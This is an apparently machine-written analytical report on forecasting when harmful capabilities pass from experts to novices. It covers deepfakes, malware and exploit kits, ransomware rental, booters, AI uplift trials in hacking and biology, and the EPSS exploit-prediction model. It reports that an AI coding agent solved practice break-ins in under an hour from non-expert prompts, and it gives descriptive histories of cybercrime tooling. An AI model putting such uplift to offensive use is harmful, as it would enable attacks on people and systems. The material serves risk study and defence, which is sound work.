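# Forecasting when a harmful capability passes from experts to novices

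## What it means for a capability to reach novices

Many harmful techniques begin as the work of a few specialists and later become usable by people with no training in them. Forecasting this change means looking for early signs, such as falling prices or the first program that needs no coding, and using them to estimate when untrained people will be able to do the same harm. Software makers, police forces, legislators and AI companies can use the time before then to prepare. Since 2023, some AI companies have tied the safeguards on a new model to what it would let an unskilled person do.

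AI looked likely to bring both hacking and laboratory biology within reach of novices, but so far the evidence suggests it has done so only for hacking. In 2025 the research institute RAND gave people with and without technical training a set of practice break-ins. Hardly anyone solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of that August. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs on its own. The agent solved each in under an hour, for less than US$20 in total, from prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. Biology was expected to follow because language models were already beating experts on written tests. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*,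 put 153 beginners in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with language models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, which stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

Neither result is conclusive. RAND's target machines had no defenders, and researchers rather than novices ran the agent. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

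### Novices, crossings and lead time

A novice is someone with general computer literacy or schooling but no training in the field concerned. Researchers define the term differently, which affects what their results mean. Hong and colleagues recruited people with minimal laboratory experience, but half of them came from biological fields. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, defined novices as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, though most of their participants could program. Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, counted anyone without direct expertise in making deepfakes (fake video or audio produced with machine learning) as a novice, including students who had taken a machine-learning course.

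AI companies have someone more capable in mind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The equivalent person in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) might hold an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. A model could therefore cross either company's threshold by helping a biology graduate, even if an office worker using the same model made no progress.

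A crossing is the point at which novices can achieve a harmful result that only experts could achieve before. Dating a crossing requires specifying both the result and the person. Carter Musheno describes this in terms of ladders and gates in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank. The gate is the point where a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and every actor starts with part of the ladder already built. The deepfake experiments show why the result must be specified. Given suitable tools, 17 of 29 participants produced a video of a man speaking a set sentence, but human examiners flagged every finished video as fake or suspicious. Novices could therefore make a fake video in 2023, but making one that passes careful examination is a separate crossing with its own date.

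Three events are also easy to confuse: novices become able to cause a harm, novices cause it, and the harm becomes common. Experiments with volunteers are evidence of ability. Police files and victims' reports are evidence of use, and only counts over time can establish that a harm has become common. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites reports since 2023 from nearly 90 schools in 28 countries of students using AI "nudify" tools to make sexual images of classmates. Few of those students can have had any training in image generation, so these are cases of use by novices.

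A harm can also become common while a small group produces most of the material. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found 24,105 fake sexual images and videos of real people on one board of the forum 4chan over 41 days. Many users only requested images or videos, which a small core of producers supplied. The busiest posted 780 items. People who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of targets, against 4.7% in earlier research. That comparison probably overstates the change, because a leading site in the earlier research accepted only celebrity targets.

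An indicator is something observable that may change before a crossing. Lead time is the interval between the indicator's signal and the crossing:

lead time = date of crossing − date of signal

A negative lead time means that the indicator moved too late to warn anyone. In practice, nobody records the day novices first become able to do something, so researchers often have to use the date of the first documented wave of harm by novices instead. This makes lead times look longer than they were, because harm takes time to happen and more time to be discovered. If an indicator moves but novices neither gain the capability nor cause a wave of harm, the signal was a false alarm, although it may take years to establish that.

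### The stages of access

Access usually widens in stages. A research demonstration shows that something is possible, typically on its inventors' own machines. Public code lets other programmers repeat it. A packaged tool then lets non-programmers run it through a menu or a button. A hosted service runs it on the provider's computers, so users install nothing, and a phone app makes it available through an app store.

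Fake images of people have been through all of these. Mehta and colleagues describe an early demonstration that used nearly two million frames of Barack Obama's weekly addresses to make his lips match a recording. FakeApp, a desktop program for swapping faces, appeared in January 2018. According to *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021), deepfake uploads to YouTube rose only slightly that month. The largest jump came a year later, when the open-source packages DeepFaceLab and FaceSwap became popular. That jump probably came from experienced makers, because Cui and colleagues classify DeepFaceLab as software for skilled users, and a fifth of the channels had uploaded three quarters of the YouTube videos.

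Hosted services reached a different group of users. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports over 200 dedicated "nudifier" services, each able to turn an uploaded photograph into a fake nude within minutes. Medeiros and colleagues cite investigations that found more than 100 such apps in the Apple and Google stores. But phone apps can be less dangerous than other forms. The easiest-to-use face-swapping apps Mehta and colleagues looked at, such as ZAO and Reface, worked with fixed audio from songs and films.

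The skill and money a user needs tend to fall at different stages. Public code is free to download, but the user needs programming skill and a suitable computer. A packaged tool requires no programming but still needs the computer. A hosted service requires neither, but charges for each use. Hardware requirements and prices vary widely by product. Cui and colleagues report that a common image model needs 8 gigabytes of graphics memory and a comparable video model needs 24, and that in one product line a video clip from a hosted service costs about 17 times as much as an image.

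Hardware costs can fall while the skill required stays the same. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used test scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models (AI models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) and found that the model size needed for a given score had shrunk about tenfold in a year. That saves money for someone who already runs models at home, but does little for a person who cannot install one.

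### Measuring the indicators

The four main indicators are required skill, cost, tooling and tutorials.

One way to measure required skill is to count the hours of training before a first success. Another is to give people of different backgrounds the same task and time limit, and see how little training is enough to succeed. Mehta and colleagues used the second method, sorting volunteers into four groups by the courses they had taken and giving them two hours. When participants had to find their own tools, 9 of 39 succeeded; when they were given tools and tutorials, 17 of 29 did. In the pilot, the hardest part had been identifying the right tool, so knowing what to look for is part of the skill. Practice may explain some of the improvement, since the second round drew on the same people.

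Experiments with AI usually measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform with an AI system than with the internet alone. The baseline can differ, so it needs checking each time. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a new model with the tools available in 2021, which are easier to beat than today's internet.

Cost is the price of a use, plus whatever equipment the user must own. The useful figure is the price of a success:

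cost per success = price per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A clip that costs $2 to make and works one time in ten costs an average of $20 per success. Puri estimated the equipment needed for abuse by splitting past campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar abuse into text, image and audio tasks and profiling the computing power each task needs. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade machines. Puri accepts that models this small may not yet do the work well enough, so the estimate is closer to the computing power needed to attempt a campaign than to the amount needed to succeed.

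For tooling, the date to record is when the first tool that needs no code came out. It can be hard to tell which tools qualify. Claude Code takes instructions in plain English, but someone has to install it first, and Sperisen and colleagues think some non-technical users would still find that daunting. They add that chatbots can now help with the installation. It helps to record what a tool leaves for the user to do, along with its release date.

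Guides, videos and posts that teach can all be counted as tutorials. In 165 days of posts from a 4chan community that makes fake nudes, Medeiros and colleagues found 811 references to guides on one text-hosting site and 3,659 posts by "educators", who share tools and answer questions. Of 71 named users who moved from talking to making images, 40 had dealt with an educator beforehand. This is only suggestive, because named users wrote under 5% of the posts and there is no comparison with users who dealt with educators but never made images. Raw counts also don't measure how good the tutorials are. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single language model.

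Another indicator worth testing against the record is how much input a tool needs, measured in photographs or seconds of recorded speech. The Obama demonstration needed two million frames of video, or about 18 hours at 30 frames a second. Cui and colleagues and Medeiros and colleagues report that about 20 pictures are enough to adapt an image model to a particular person, and the hosted services need one. Needing less input widens the range of victims as well as offenders, since few private people have hours of video online but nearly everyone has a photograph.

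The other is demand. Medeiros and colleagues counted 26,523 requests for images or the means of making them, and 983 (3.7%) drew a public reply that supplied something. Large unmet demand gives people a reason to learn, or to pay a hosted service. Demand also helps distinguish capabilities that novices will take up from those they could use but will mostly ignore.

### Why the slowest step decides the date

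To produce most harmful results, a novice has to complete several steps. Suppose there are five, and a novice has a 60% chance of passing each of the first four on reaching it, and a 2% chance of passing the last. Multiplying the five chances gives the share of novices who finish, about 0.26%.

| | Each of four steps | Hardest step | Finishers per 1,000 novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 2% | 3 |
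| Four steps made easy | 95% | 2% | 16 |
| Only the hardest step eased | 60% | 60% | 78 |
| Both changes | 95% | 60% | 489 |

If four of the five steps become easy, only 16 in every 1,000 people finish. Even if those four became certain, no more than 20 could finish, because the chance of finishing can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest step. The last row matters most to a forecaster. Progress on the four easier steps has little effect on the results until the hardest step also becomes easier, and then the number of finishers jumps from 16 to 489. If each step becomes easy in a different year, the capability reaches novices in the latest of those years, regardless of the average.

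The laboratory trial's results resemble the second row. A larger share of the language-model group completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, and 68.8% of that group succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. Only four people in one group and five in the other finished the core sequence, too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. But on problems that need only a computer, Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Laboratory work depends more on tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to pass on in writing, and this largely explains the difference.

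In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on RAND's hacking trial of 157 people. AI helped novices most with the opening questions of each attack, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The researchers recommend focusing measurement on bottleneck tasks, where a small gain could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

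Even when a typical novice would fail, a capability can cause widespread harm if enough people try to use it. If a million novices try, a 1.6% success rate means 16,000 successes. With a dangerous pathogen, one success could be too many. A forecast of when a capability will reach novices therefore has to state what success rate counts as reaching them.

### The five dates

Seven capabilities have histories long enough, or well enough measured, to compare: malware kits, exploits for software flaws, face swapping, voice cloning, 3D-printed guns, laboratory biology and hacking with AI agents. Five dates put them on a common footing:

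- the first demonstration
- the first public code
- the first packaged tool
- the first hosted service
- the first documented wave of novice harm.

Phone apps don't get a separate date because most are packaged tools or front ends for hosted services. For guns, the published design file takes the place of code. A wave means repeated incidents involving unconnected novices, so a single arrest does not count. Some dates will be blank, and a blank date for the wave can mean either that no wave has happened or that nobody was counting incidents. Predicting a date from a trend in price or skill is a separate problem.

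## Malware kits, from virus generators to rented ransomware

Malware kits are programs that let people make or spread malicious software without writing it themselves. The first appeared around 1990, and security companies have warned ever since that kits would open computer crime to amateurs. Over the following decades, kits and services took over one part of the work after another, from writing a virus to breaking into a victim's browser, but they helped much less with turning a break-in into money.

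### Virus generators and the Kournikova worm

The first known kit, the Virus Construction Set, made working viruses for users who didn't know assembly language, the low-level code in which programmers then wrote most viruses. Virus Bulletin (1992), a British trade journal, dates the kit to 1990, while *Virus Construction Kits* (Fuhs, 1994) dates it to 1991. Every virus it produced was 1,077 bytes long and contained the same code, so antivirus programs could catch them all with a single search pattern.

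Two better kits followed in the summer of 1992. The Virus Creation Laboratory had menus for choosing a virus's features. Its author gave it away and offered technical support, as The Independent's *Nowhere Man offers computer virus revenge* reported. Its rival, PS-MPC, left more to the user, who had to edit a configuration file and then use separate software to turn the kit's output into a runnable program. Fuhs thought that anyone who could write simple batch commands would finish the configuration file in a few minutes. A French kit called GENVIR let users choose all their options but asked for 120 francs before making the virus. Fuhs did not know whether anyone had paid.

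Antivirus researchers feared that someone would post them a disk with a thousand new viruses made in a weekend. Around 1997, somebody made 15,000 viruses from one kit. According to an analyst in Computerworld New Zealand's *Virus toolkits hand amateurs lethal weapon*, nearly every antivirus company's software detected all of them. Viruses from the same kit were easy to recognise because they shared large blocks of code.

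Few kit-made viruses spread. Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo* reports that the two 1992 kits produced dozens of viruses within a year, but a PS-MPC virus accounted for only one of the 85 incidents in the January 1995 figures from Virus Bulletin (1995). The kits could already do local harm, though. Fuhs mentions a disgruntled employee who infected a company's computers with kit-made viruses.

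According to an analyst in Information Security News, the first kit-made virus to spread rapidly appeared in February 2001. Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman, used a free generator by an Argentine programmer to make a worm disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova. When someone opened the attachment, the worm mailed itself to everyone in their address book. De Wit hardly had to change the generator's default options, and its encryption feature got the worm past many antivirus products.

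Pinsent Masons' *Confession by author of Anna Kournikova virus* cites estimates of millions of infected computers, although the worm destroyed no data and spread less than the Love Bug had the year before. Graham Cluley's *Memories of the Anna Kournikova worm* recounts that De Wit confessed to his parents and that Dutch police arrested him on 14 February. The prosecutor asked for 240 hours of community service, according to Pinsent Masons' *Kournikova virus author on trial*.

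The most likely reason for the long delay is that writing the virus was no longer the hardest step. Viruses in the early 1990s depended on people exchanging infected disks and files to spread. By 2001, many offices used email programs that would run a script from an attachment and let it use the address book. The kits had little to do with that change. Defenders could also reverse it with little effort. One American insurer blocked all attachments of that type and stopped about 30 copies of the worm in three hours.

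### Exploit kits for sale and for rent

In 2006 Russian sellers brought out a different kind of product, the exploit kit. It sits on a web server, checks which browser and plug-ins each visitor has, and uses a matching exploit to install a program on the visitor's computer. WebAttacker, one of the first, had exploits for seven known flaws. *How Attack Toolkits Impact the Cyber-Underground* (Prince, 2011) gives its early price as $15, and eWeek's *Do-it-yourself spyware kit sells for $20* reported that buyers also got technical support. According to SC World's *Spyware kits for sale*, buyers only had to send spam that drew people to the site. In the same article, the security company Sophos warned that such kits would attract unskilled opportunists.

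MPack came out the same year. Its three Russian programmers charged $700 to $1,000, including a year of support, according to The Register's *MPack developer on automated infection kit* (2007). The Register's *Psst* (2007) reported that pirates were by then selling copies at up to 85% off, which would bring a $1,000 kit down to $150. In June 2007 attackers used MPack on more than 10,000 websites, most of them Italian, according to Virus Bulletin's *Mpack packs punch in Italy* (2007). The SANS Internet Storm Center passed on a report of at least 80,000 compromised internet addresses.

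List prices then rose. By April 2010, kits cost from a few hundred dollars to over $10,000 (KrebsOnSecurity, 2010). A licence for the Phoenix kit cost $400 in November 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Cheaper ways of getting a kit were appearing at the same time, so anyone forecasting access from list prices would have wrongly concluded that kits were moving out of novices' reach.

The most important development was rental, which *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) described. The seller of the Blackhole kit rented out servers with the kit already running for $500 a month, or from $50 for shorter periods. He also registered the web addresses and kept the exploits up to date. This saved customers a lot of work, because the addresses that exploit kits used stayed active for a median of only 2.5 hours.

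A Blackhole customer still had to attract victims and supply the malware to install on their computers. Other services sold visitors. One paid website owners $0.80 to $3.00 for every thousand visitors they redirected. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed it infecting 9–14% of visitors, far below the 45–50% that MPack's seller had claimed for his kit. If Blackhole also infected 9–14% of bought visitors, the traffic for each infected computer cost between about half a cent and 3 cents, not including the kit's rent.

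The newest exploits remained expensive. A kit called Cool, probably made by the same people as Blackhole, cost $10,000 a month, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Twice in late 2012, a new exploit appeared in Blackhole soon after a researcher publicly reported its use in Cool. Customers of Blackhole, the cheaper kit, therefore got exploits that defenders already knew about, which worked mainly on computers whose owners had not installed updates.

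Two sets of measurements show how common kits became. SecurityWeek's *Attack Toolkits Dominating the Threat Landscape* reports that the security company Symantec attributed 61% of the web attacks it detected between July 2009 and June 2010 to kits. MPack accounted for 48% of the kits on malicious websites, NeoSploit for 31% and Zeus for 19%. Grier and colleagues examined 77,000 malicious web addresses in spring 2012 and traced 29% to the Blackhole kit.

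Neither set measures how many of the attackers were novices. Grier and colleagues found 32 families of malware spreading through kits and similar web attacks, including many of the most prominent, so professional criminals were also renting kits to save themselves work they could have done. Symantec's percentages would be the same if most customers had been experts, though its claim that kits let "even a malicious novice" launch an attack may well be true.

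### Zeus, booters and rented ransomware

Zeus, which appeared in 2007, was a kit for stealing from bank accounts. Each buyer could generate a customised version of the program, which copied the password when a victim logged in to a bank. It could also alter the bank's page to ask for a card's PIN. Version 2.0 sold for up to $8,000 in 2010. Symantec compared this with WebAttacker's $15 price to show that prices were rising, although the products did different jobs.

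A buyer of Zeus still had to infect computers and move the stolen money without getting caught. In September 2010 police arrested members of a ring that had allegedly used it to take more than $70 million in 18 months. Some of the newcomers to cybercrime that SecurityWeek describes were novices at programming but had experience with money laundering, a skill the kit did not supply.

Zeus's source code leaked in May 2011. FireEye's *Advanced Threat Report 2H2011* noted more variants that year and speculated that the leak was the reason. Public code usually comes before a packaged tool, but Zeus's code became public four years after the tool. The leak mainly helped programmers, who could now build and sell their own versions without paying for the code.

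Booter sites left the customer with far less to do. A booter is a hosted service that carries out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, flooding a chosen internet address with traffic until it stops working. By 2008, free programs such as LOIC could send this kind of traffic at the press of a button, but they used the attacker's own internet connection, so one person could achieve little. Booters, which spread in the early 2010s, supplied the missing capacity for a small fee. Many customers only wanted to knock an opponent or a school offline, so they had no money to collect or launder.

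In September 2016 the creators of Mirai published its source code. Mirai took over cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords and used them for DDoS attacks. Running a copy required some technical knowledge, but people with that knowledge could build a network of hijacked devices and rent it out. When police shut down webstresser.org, a site that sold DDoS attacks, in April 2018, it had more than 136,000 registered users. Few can have been experts, since an expert would have had little reason to pay.

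Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, existed long before criminals could rent it. The first known example was distributed on floppy disks in 1989. In 2015 a Turkish programmer published working ransomware code for teaching purposes, and a site called Tox began generating ransomware for anyone who registered, in return for 20% of the ransom. The customer had to get the program onto victims' computers. Tox collected the payments in bitcoin, which was easier than taking money from a bank account with a stolen password.

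### The CERT chart

A widely copied chart from the CERT Coordination Center, an American organisation that has handled internet security incidents since 1988, presents this history as two crossing lines. The sophistication of attacks rises while the knowledge of intruders falls. *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002) reproduces the chart for the years 1980 to 2000. Lipson attributes the pattern to skilled attackers building toolkits that novices can use with a click of the mouse.

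Lipson cites no data for either line. The vertical axis runs from "Low" to "High" without units, and the chart's only source is CERT itself. CERT counted incidents, which rose from 6 in 1988 to 52,658 in 2001, but those counts don't measure the attackers' skill. CERT also had plenty of experience with attack tools, and its *Overview of Attack Trends* describes their growing automation. The chart is therefore an informed opinion and is unsuitable for measuring how quickly the required skill fell.

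It's also unclear what the lines represent. Lipson describes the falling line as the knowledge of the average attacker. That average would drop if many novices started making simple attacks, even if difficult attacks stayed just as hard. The rising line depends on what people call sophisticated. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that reports describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, including very ordinary ones, and explain how incentives encourage the exaggeration.

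### What buyers could find on eight markets

If kits had opened cybercrime to anyone, a newcomer with some money should have been able to buy every step. To test this, *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018) divided eight types of profit-making cybercrime, such as ransomware and card fraud, into 13 components and searched for them among 44,060 listings on eight anonymous online markets, from Silk Road in 2011 to AlphaBay in 2017. Software trained on 1,500 hand-labelled listings sorted the listings with an average precision of 78%. The researchers estimated sales from buyers' feedback, so the revenue figures are conservative.

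They found listings for ten of the components:

| Component | Listings | Vendors | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | 12,125 | 2,076 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites, proxies and hacked computers | 664 | 293 | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam services | 550 | 216 | $97,280 |
| Phone numbers and accounts | 261 | 148 | $74,587 |
| Malware, including ransomware | 310 | 162 | $57,598 |
| Botnets and DDoS services | 125 | 79 | $46,904 |
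| Exploits | 115 | 75 | $17,603 |
| Remote-access tools | 105 | 65 | $16,070 |
| Malicious phone apps | 144 | 75 | $12,815 |
| Hosting | 20 | 15 | $1,182 |

Cash-out, the step of turning stolen data or access into money, brought in about 93% of the revenue. The other nine components together earned about $610,000 in six years. Buyers spent $2.6 million on guides, over four times as much, and the most popular guides were about bitcoin, "making money" and scams.

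The cash-out category was large, but its best-selling listings left buyers to do much of the work themselves. These listings were computer-generated card numbers that no bank had issued, full details of stolen cards, and guides to making money or recruiting money mules, who receive stolen funds and pass them on. A person who bought a stolen card number still had to use it to get something of value before the bank noticed. Some vendors exchanged bitcoin for cash, which came closer to a complete service.

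The researchers found no sellers of malicious JavaScript, of web injects (code that alters a bank's page on the victim's screen), or of the "customer service" that fraudsters use to guide victims through a payment. Vendors of phone services sold numbers and accounts, but did not provide people to call victims and persuade them. The exploits on sale were mostly ordinary ones for Microsoft Office and browsers. Buyers of a rare exploit for an iPhone or for Chrome would have had to look in specialised or private markets.

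The FBI put ransomware's takings at over $1 billion in 2016, and the main parts of a ransomware business, including the malware and the means of spreading it, seemed to be on sale. Van Wegberg and colleagues reasoned that if these parts were enough, profits on that scale should have attracted many newcomers to buy them. But monthly revenue from everything except cash-out grew only from about $5,000 in 2013 to $15,000 in 2017. The researchers concluded that some critical steps were still hard to outsource.

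That conclusion is stronger for one-off purchases than for rental. The researchers acknowledge that these markets are badly suited to subscriptions, profit-sharing schemes and services in languages other than English. Blackhole and Tox were services of this kind, so low sales of exploits and ransomware on the eight markets don't show that few people were renting them elsewhere. The study does rule out the simplest version of the claim, that a novice could buy a complete criminal business from a public catalogue. It also singles out booters as highly standardised products whose customers seemed to be mostly consumers attacking other consumers.

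### How access narrowed again

The number of exploit kits grew from 2006 to 2013 and fell sharply in 2014, according to Trend Micro's *Exploit Kits*. In October 2013 Russian police had arrested the man behind the Blackhole kit, who called himself Paunch. His customers moved to other kits, and Angler came to dominate the market. Angler disappeared in June 2016, shortly after Russian police arrested the gang behind the Lurk banking malware. Smaller kits such as RIG carried on, but none matched Angler's reach.

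Arrests explain the sudden drops, but a new kit had replaced Blackhole and could have replaced Angler. By 2016 the kits were also running out of easy targets. They had relied on old flaws in Flash, Java and PDF readers, and on people who did not install updates. Browser makers responded by updating their software automatically, blocking plug-ins and isolating web pages from the rest of the computer. Adobe ended support for Flash in December 2020.

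These changes made renting out exploits less profitable. An exploit that works on an up-to-date browser is expensive to find, and it loses its value once the browser's maker discovers and fixes the flaw. Sharing it among hundreds of customers makes discovery much more likely. Its owner could therefore earn more by selling it privately, so cheap kits came to rely on flaws that affected fewer and fewer people.

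Novices lost a convenient way of breaking into computers, but criminals could still install malware by persuading someone to open an attachment, and many went back to doing so. Ransomware rental also became closed to beginners. REvil, which began in 2019, attacked whole company networks and rented its software only to partners who already knew how to break into them.

### Dates and indicator readings

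The five dates differ by product. A dash means that no date is clear from the record.

| Product | First demonstration | Public code | Packaged tool | Hosted service | Wave of novice harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus generators | Early 1980s | By 1992 | 1990 | – | None; one large incident in 2001 |
| Exploit kits | By 2006 | – | 2006 | By 2012 | Unknown |
| Zeus | 2007 | 2011 (leak) | 2007 | – | Unknown |
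| DDoS attacks | 1990s | By 2000 | By 2008 | Early 2010s | By 2018 |
| Ransomware | 1989 | 2015 | 2015 | 2015 | Unknown |

The release of new tools was the earliest signal, but it was a poor guide to timing. Eleven years passed between the first virus generator and the Kournikova worm, which was only a single incident. A forecast made in 1992 of a wave of amateur viruses would have been wrong for the rest of the decade. With exploit kits, only about a year separated WebAttacker from the mass attack in Italy, but nobody established how skilled those attackers were.

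List prices rose between 2006 and 2012, so they would have misled a forecaster who used them to judge whether kits were becoming easier to get. The price of the cheapest working access, whether a pirated copy or a short rental, was a better measure. Tutorials were not much use as a warning sign because they were good from the start. Fuhs judged in 1994, seven years before the Kournikova worm, that the instructions supplied with virus kits were sufficient even for beginners.

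The most useful way to gauge the skill each product required was to list what it left for the buyer to do. Someone with a virus generator had to find a way to spread the virus, and someone with Zeus had to infect computers and launder money. A booter's customer only had to choose a target and pay. The evidence of large-scale use by novices is also clearest for booters.

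## Software flaws and the prediction of which will be attacked

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) already uses indicators of access, such as public exploit code and ready-made attack modules, to forecast which software flaws will be attacked. Every day it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each publicly listed flaw within 30 days. In the history of malware kits, new tool releases were a poor guide to timing, but that history contains only a handful of products. EPSS learns from thousands of attacked flaws, enough to measure how much a new tool changes the probability of an attack.

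### From published flaw to attack

People who find a flaw usually report it to the software's maker, which releases a patch. The flaw also gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, run by the American organisation MITRE. Once the flaw and patch are public, defenders know what to fix, but attackers can also compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Someone may then publish a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates the flaw but may not work reliably on other people's machines. A weaponised exploit works reliably and often comes as a module for a toolkit such as Metasploit, which security testers also use. Attackers still need unpatched machines, but these are plentiful. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which fixed a median of 15.5% of their open flaws in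 a month.

Most flaws are never attacked. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, found evidence of attacks on 921 of 25,159 flaws (3.7%) within a year of publication. Only 44% of the flaws published in the study's two-year window appeared in companies' security scans, partly because companies don't use all the affected software. Attackers also need fewer exploits than one might expect because, as Allodi (2017) points out in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, a new exploit may add few victims if the old ones still work.

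### How EPSS makes a forecast

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has published EPSS scores since January 2021. The first version used 16 facts about each flaw to estimate the chance of an attack within a year. The second version shortened the period to 30 days because companies mostly decide what to patch one month at a time.

The third version, which Jacobs and colleagues described in 2023, used 1,477 inputs. They cover:

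- exploit code on the websites Exploit-DB and GitHub, and modules in Metasploit
- support for the flaw in four other security-testing tools
- mentions on Twitter over the past 7, 30 and 90 days, and appearances on lists of notable flaws
- features of the flaw, such as its age, its type, the software's vendor and the components of its severity score.

To train the model, the researchers collected 6.4 million records, each pairing a flaw with a day on which someone tried to exploit it. The records came from security companies' sensors and from honeypots, which are decoy machines set up to attract attacks. The model is a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. The researchers trained it on data up to 31 October 2022, used it to score every flaw as of 1 December, and compared the scores with the attacks of the next 30 days.

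Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged flaws that attackers went on to use, and recall is the share of attacked flaws that the model had flagged:

precision = attacked flaws flagged ÷ all flaws flagged

recall = attacked flaws flagged ÷ all flaws attacked

Lowering the cut-off for flagging a flaw raises recall but usually reduces precision. The table gives the results for December 2022 at the cut-off that best balanced the two. The last column summarises performance over all cut-offs, with 1 as a perfect score. The first row uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the industry's standard severity rating, from 0 to 10.

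| Method | Cut-off | Precision | Recall | Share of all flaws flagged | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 9.7 | 6.5% | 32.3% | 13.7% | 0.051 |
| EPSS version 1 | 0.20 | 43.0% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 0.300 |
| EPSS version 2 | 0.16 | 45.5% | 44.8% | 4.0% | 0.429 |
| EPSS version 3 | 0.36 | 78.5% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 0.780 |

Version 3 flagged about 6,700 of 192,000 flaws. Around 5,300 of those were attacked and 1,400 were false alarms. The model missed about 2,500 other flaws that were attacked. The comparison is a little unfair to version 1, which its designers built to predict attacks over a year.

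The current version is the fifth, released on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from the company that maintains the model, reports a score of 0.633 on data from May 2026, against 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.780 for version 3, because version 4 added new kinds of evidence of attacks, such as detections on individual computers.

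### Tools count for more than severity

Published exploit code contributed more to version 3's scores than any other type of input. The most influential single input was the number of references in a flaw's CVE entry, a rough measure of how much attention the flaw had received.

A very simple rule can also be fairly precise. Patching only the flaws with a Metasploit module in December 2022 would have given a precision of 60.5%, but a recall of just 14.9%. Severity scores give higher recall but lower precision. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that patching everything rated 7 or above meant patching 50.7% of all flaws to cover 74.6% of the attacked ones. With version 4 of EPSS, patching 6% of flaws achieved about the same coverage.

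The 2019 model is simple enough to work through by hand. It adds up a weight for each fact about a flaw, which gives the logarithm of the odds of an attack within a year. The odds then convert to a probability:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log odds))

Jacobs and colleagues applied their model to BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's remote-desktop software. The model starts every flaw at log-odds of −6.18. BlueKeep gains 2.44 for being in a Microsoft product, 0.57 for letting an attacker run code, 0.23 for being exploitable remotely and 2.42 for its ten references. Without any exploit code, the total is about −0.52, which is a 37% probability of attack. A published proof of concept adds 1.50, and a weaponised exploit adds another 2.00.

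The same additions have a very different effect on a flaw that starts at 0.8%, the median estimate in the 2019 sample:

| Exploit code available | BlueKeep | Flaw starting at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.8% |
| Proof of concept | 73% | 3.5% |
| Proof of concept and weaponised exploit | 95% | 21% |

In both columns, the proof of concept multiplies the odds of attack by about 4.5, and the weaponised exploit multiplies them by a further 7.4. Together they make an attack on BlueKeep nearly certain, but a forecaster who took the weaponised exploit as a sure sign of attack on the second flaw would be wrong about four times in five.

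### Prices on a Russian market

Public exploit code is free, but criminals also buy exploits. Allodi spent about six months gaining admission to a Russian cybercrime forum and studied its trade from July 2010 to April 2017. Vendors there offered 89 exploits for 57 flaws, in packages that cost between $100 and $8,000.

Allodi then checked 78 of these exploits against the security company Symantec's records of attacks, allowing at least a year for attacks to show up. Symantec had detected 66 of them in large-scale use. That is a far higher share than among published flaws in general, partly because vendors choose flaws that their customers will want to exploit.

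With other factors held equal, doubling a package's price was associated with roughly half the odds of large-scale attacks. Doubling the number of replies to its advertisement, a measure of buyers' interest, was associated with slightly more than twice the odds. Severity also helped predict attacks once an exploit was on the market. Attackers had used 93% of the exploits for critical flaws and 62% of the others.

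The estimates are rough, since only 12 of the exploits had not been used on a large scale. Allodi presents them as correlations and does not claim that low prices cause attacks. The replies are especially hard to interpret because they span the whole time an advertisement was up, so some buyers may have become interested after hearing that an exploit worked.

### Whether the signals come first

People sometimes publish exploit code because attacks have already begun and defenders need it to test their own systems, which makes the code less useful as a warning. In other cases, attackers never need public code. The security company VulnCheck (2026) found that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks were first discovered through zero-day attacks, which begin before the software's maker knows of the flaw. About a third still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

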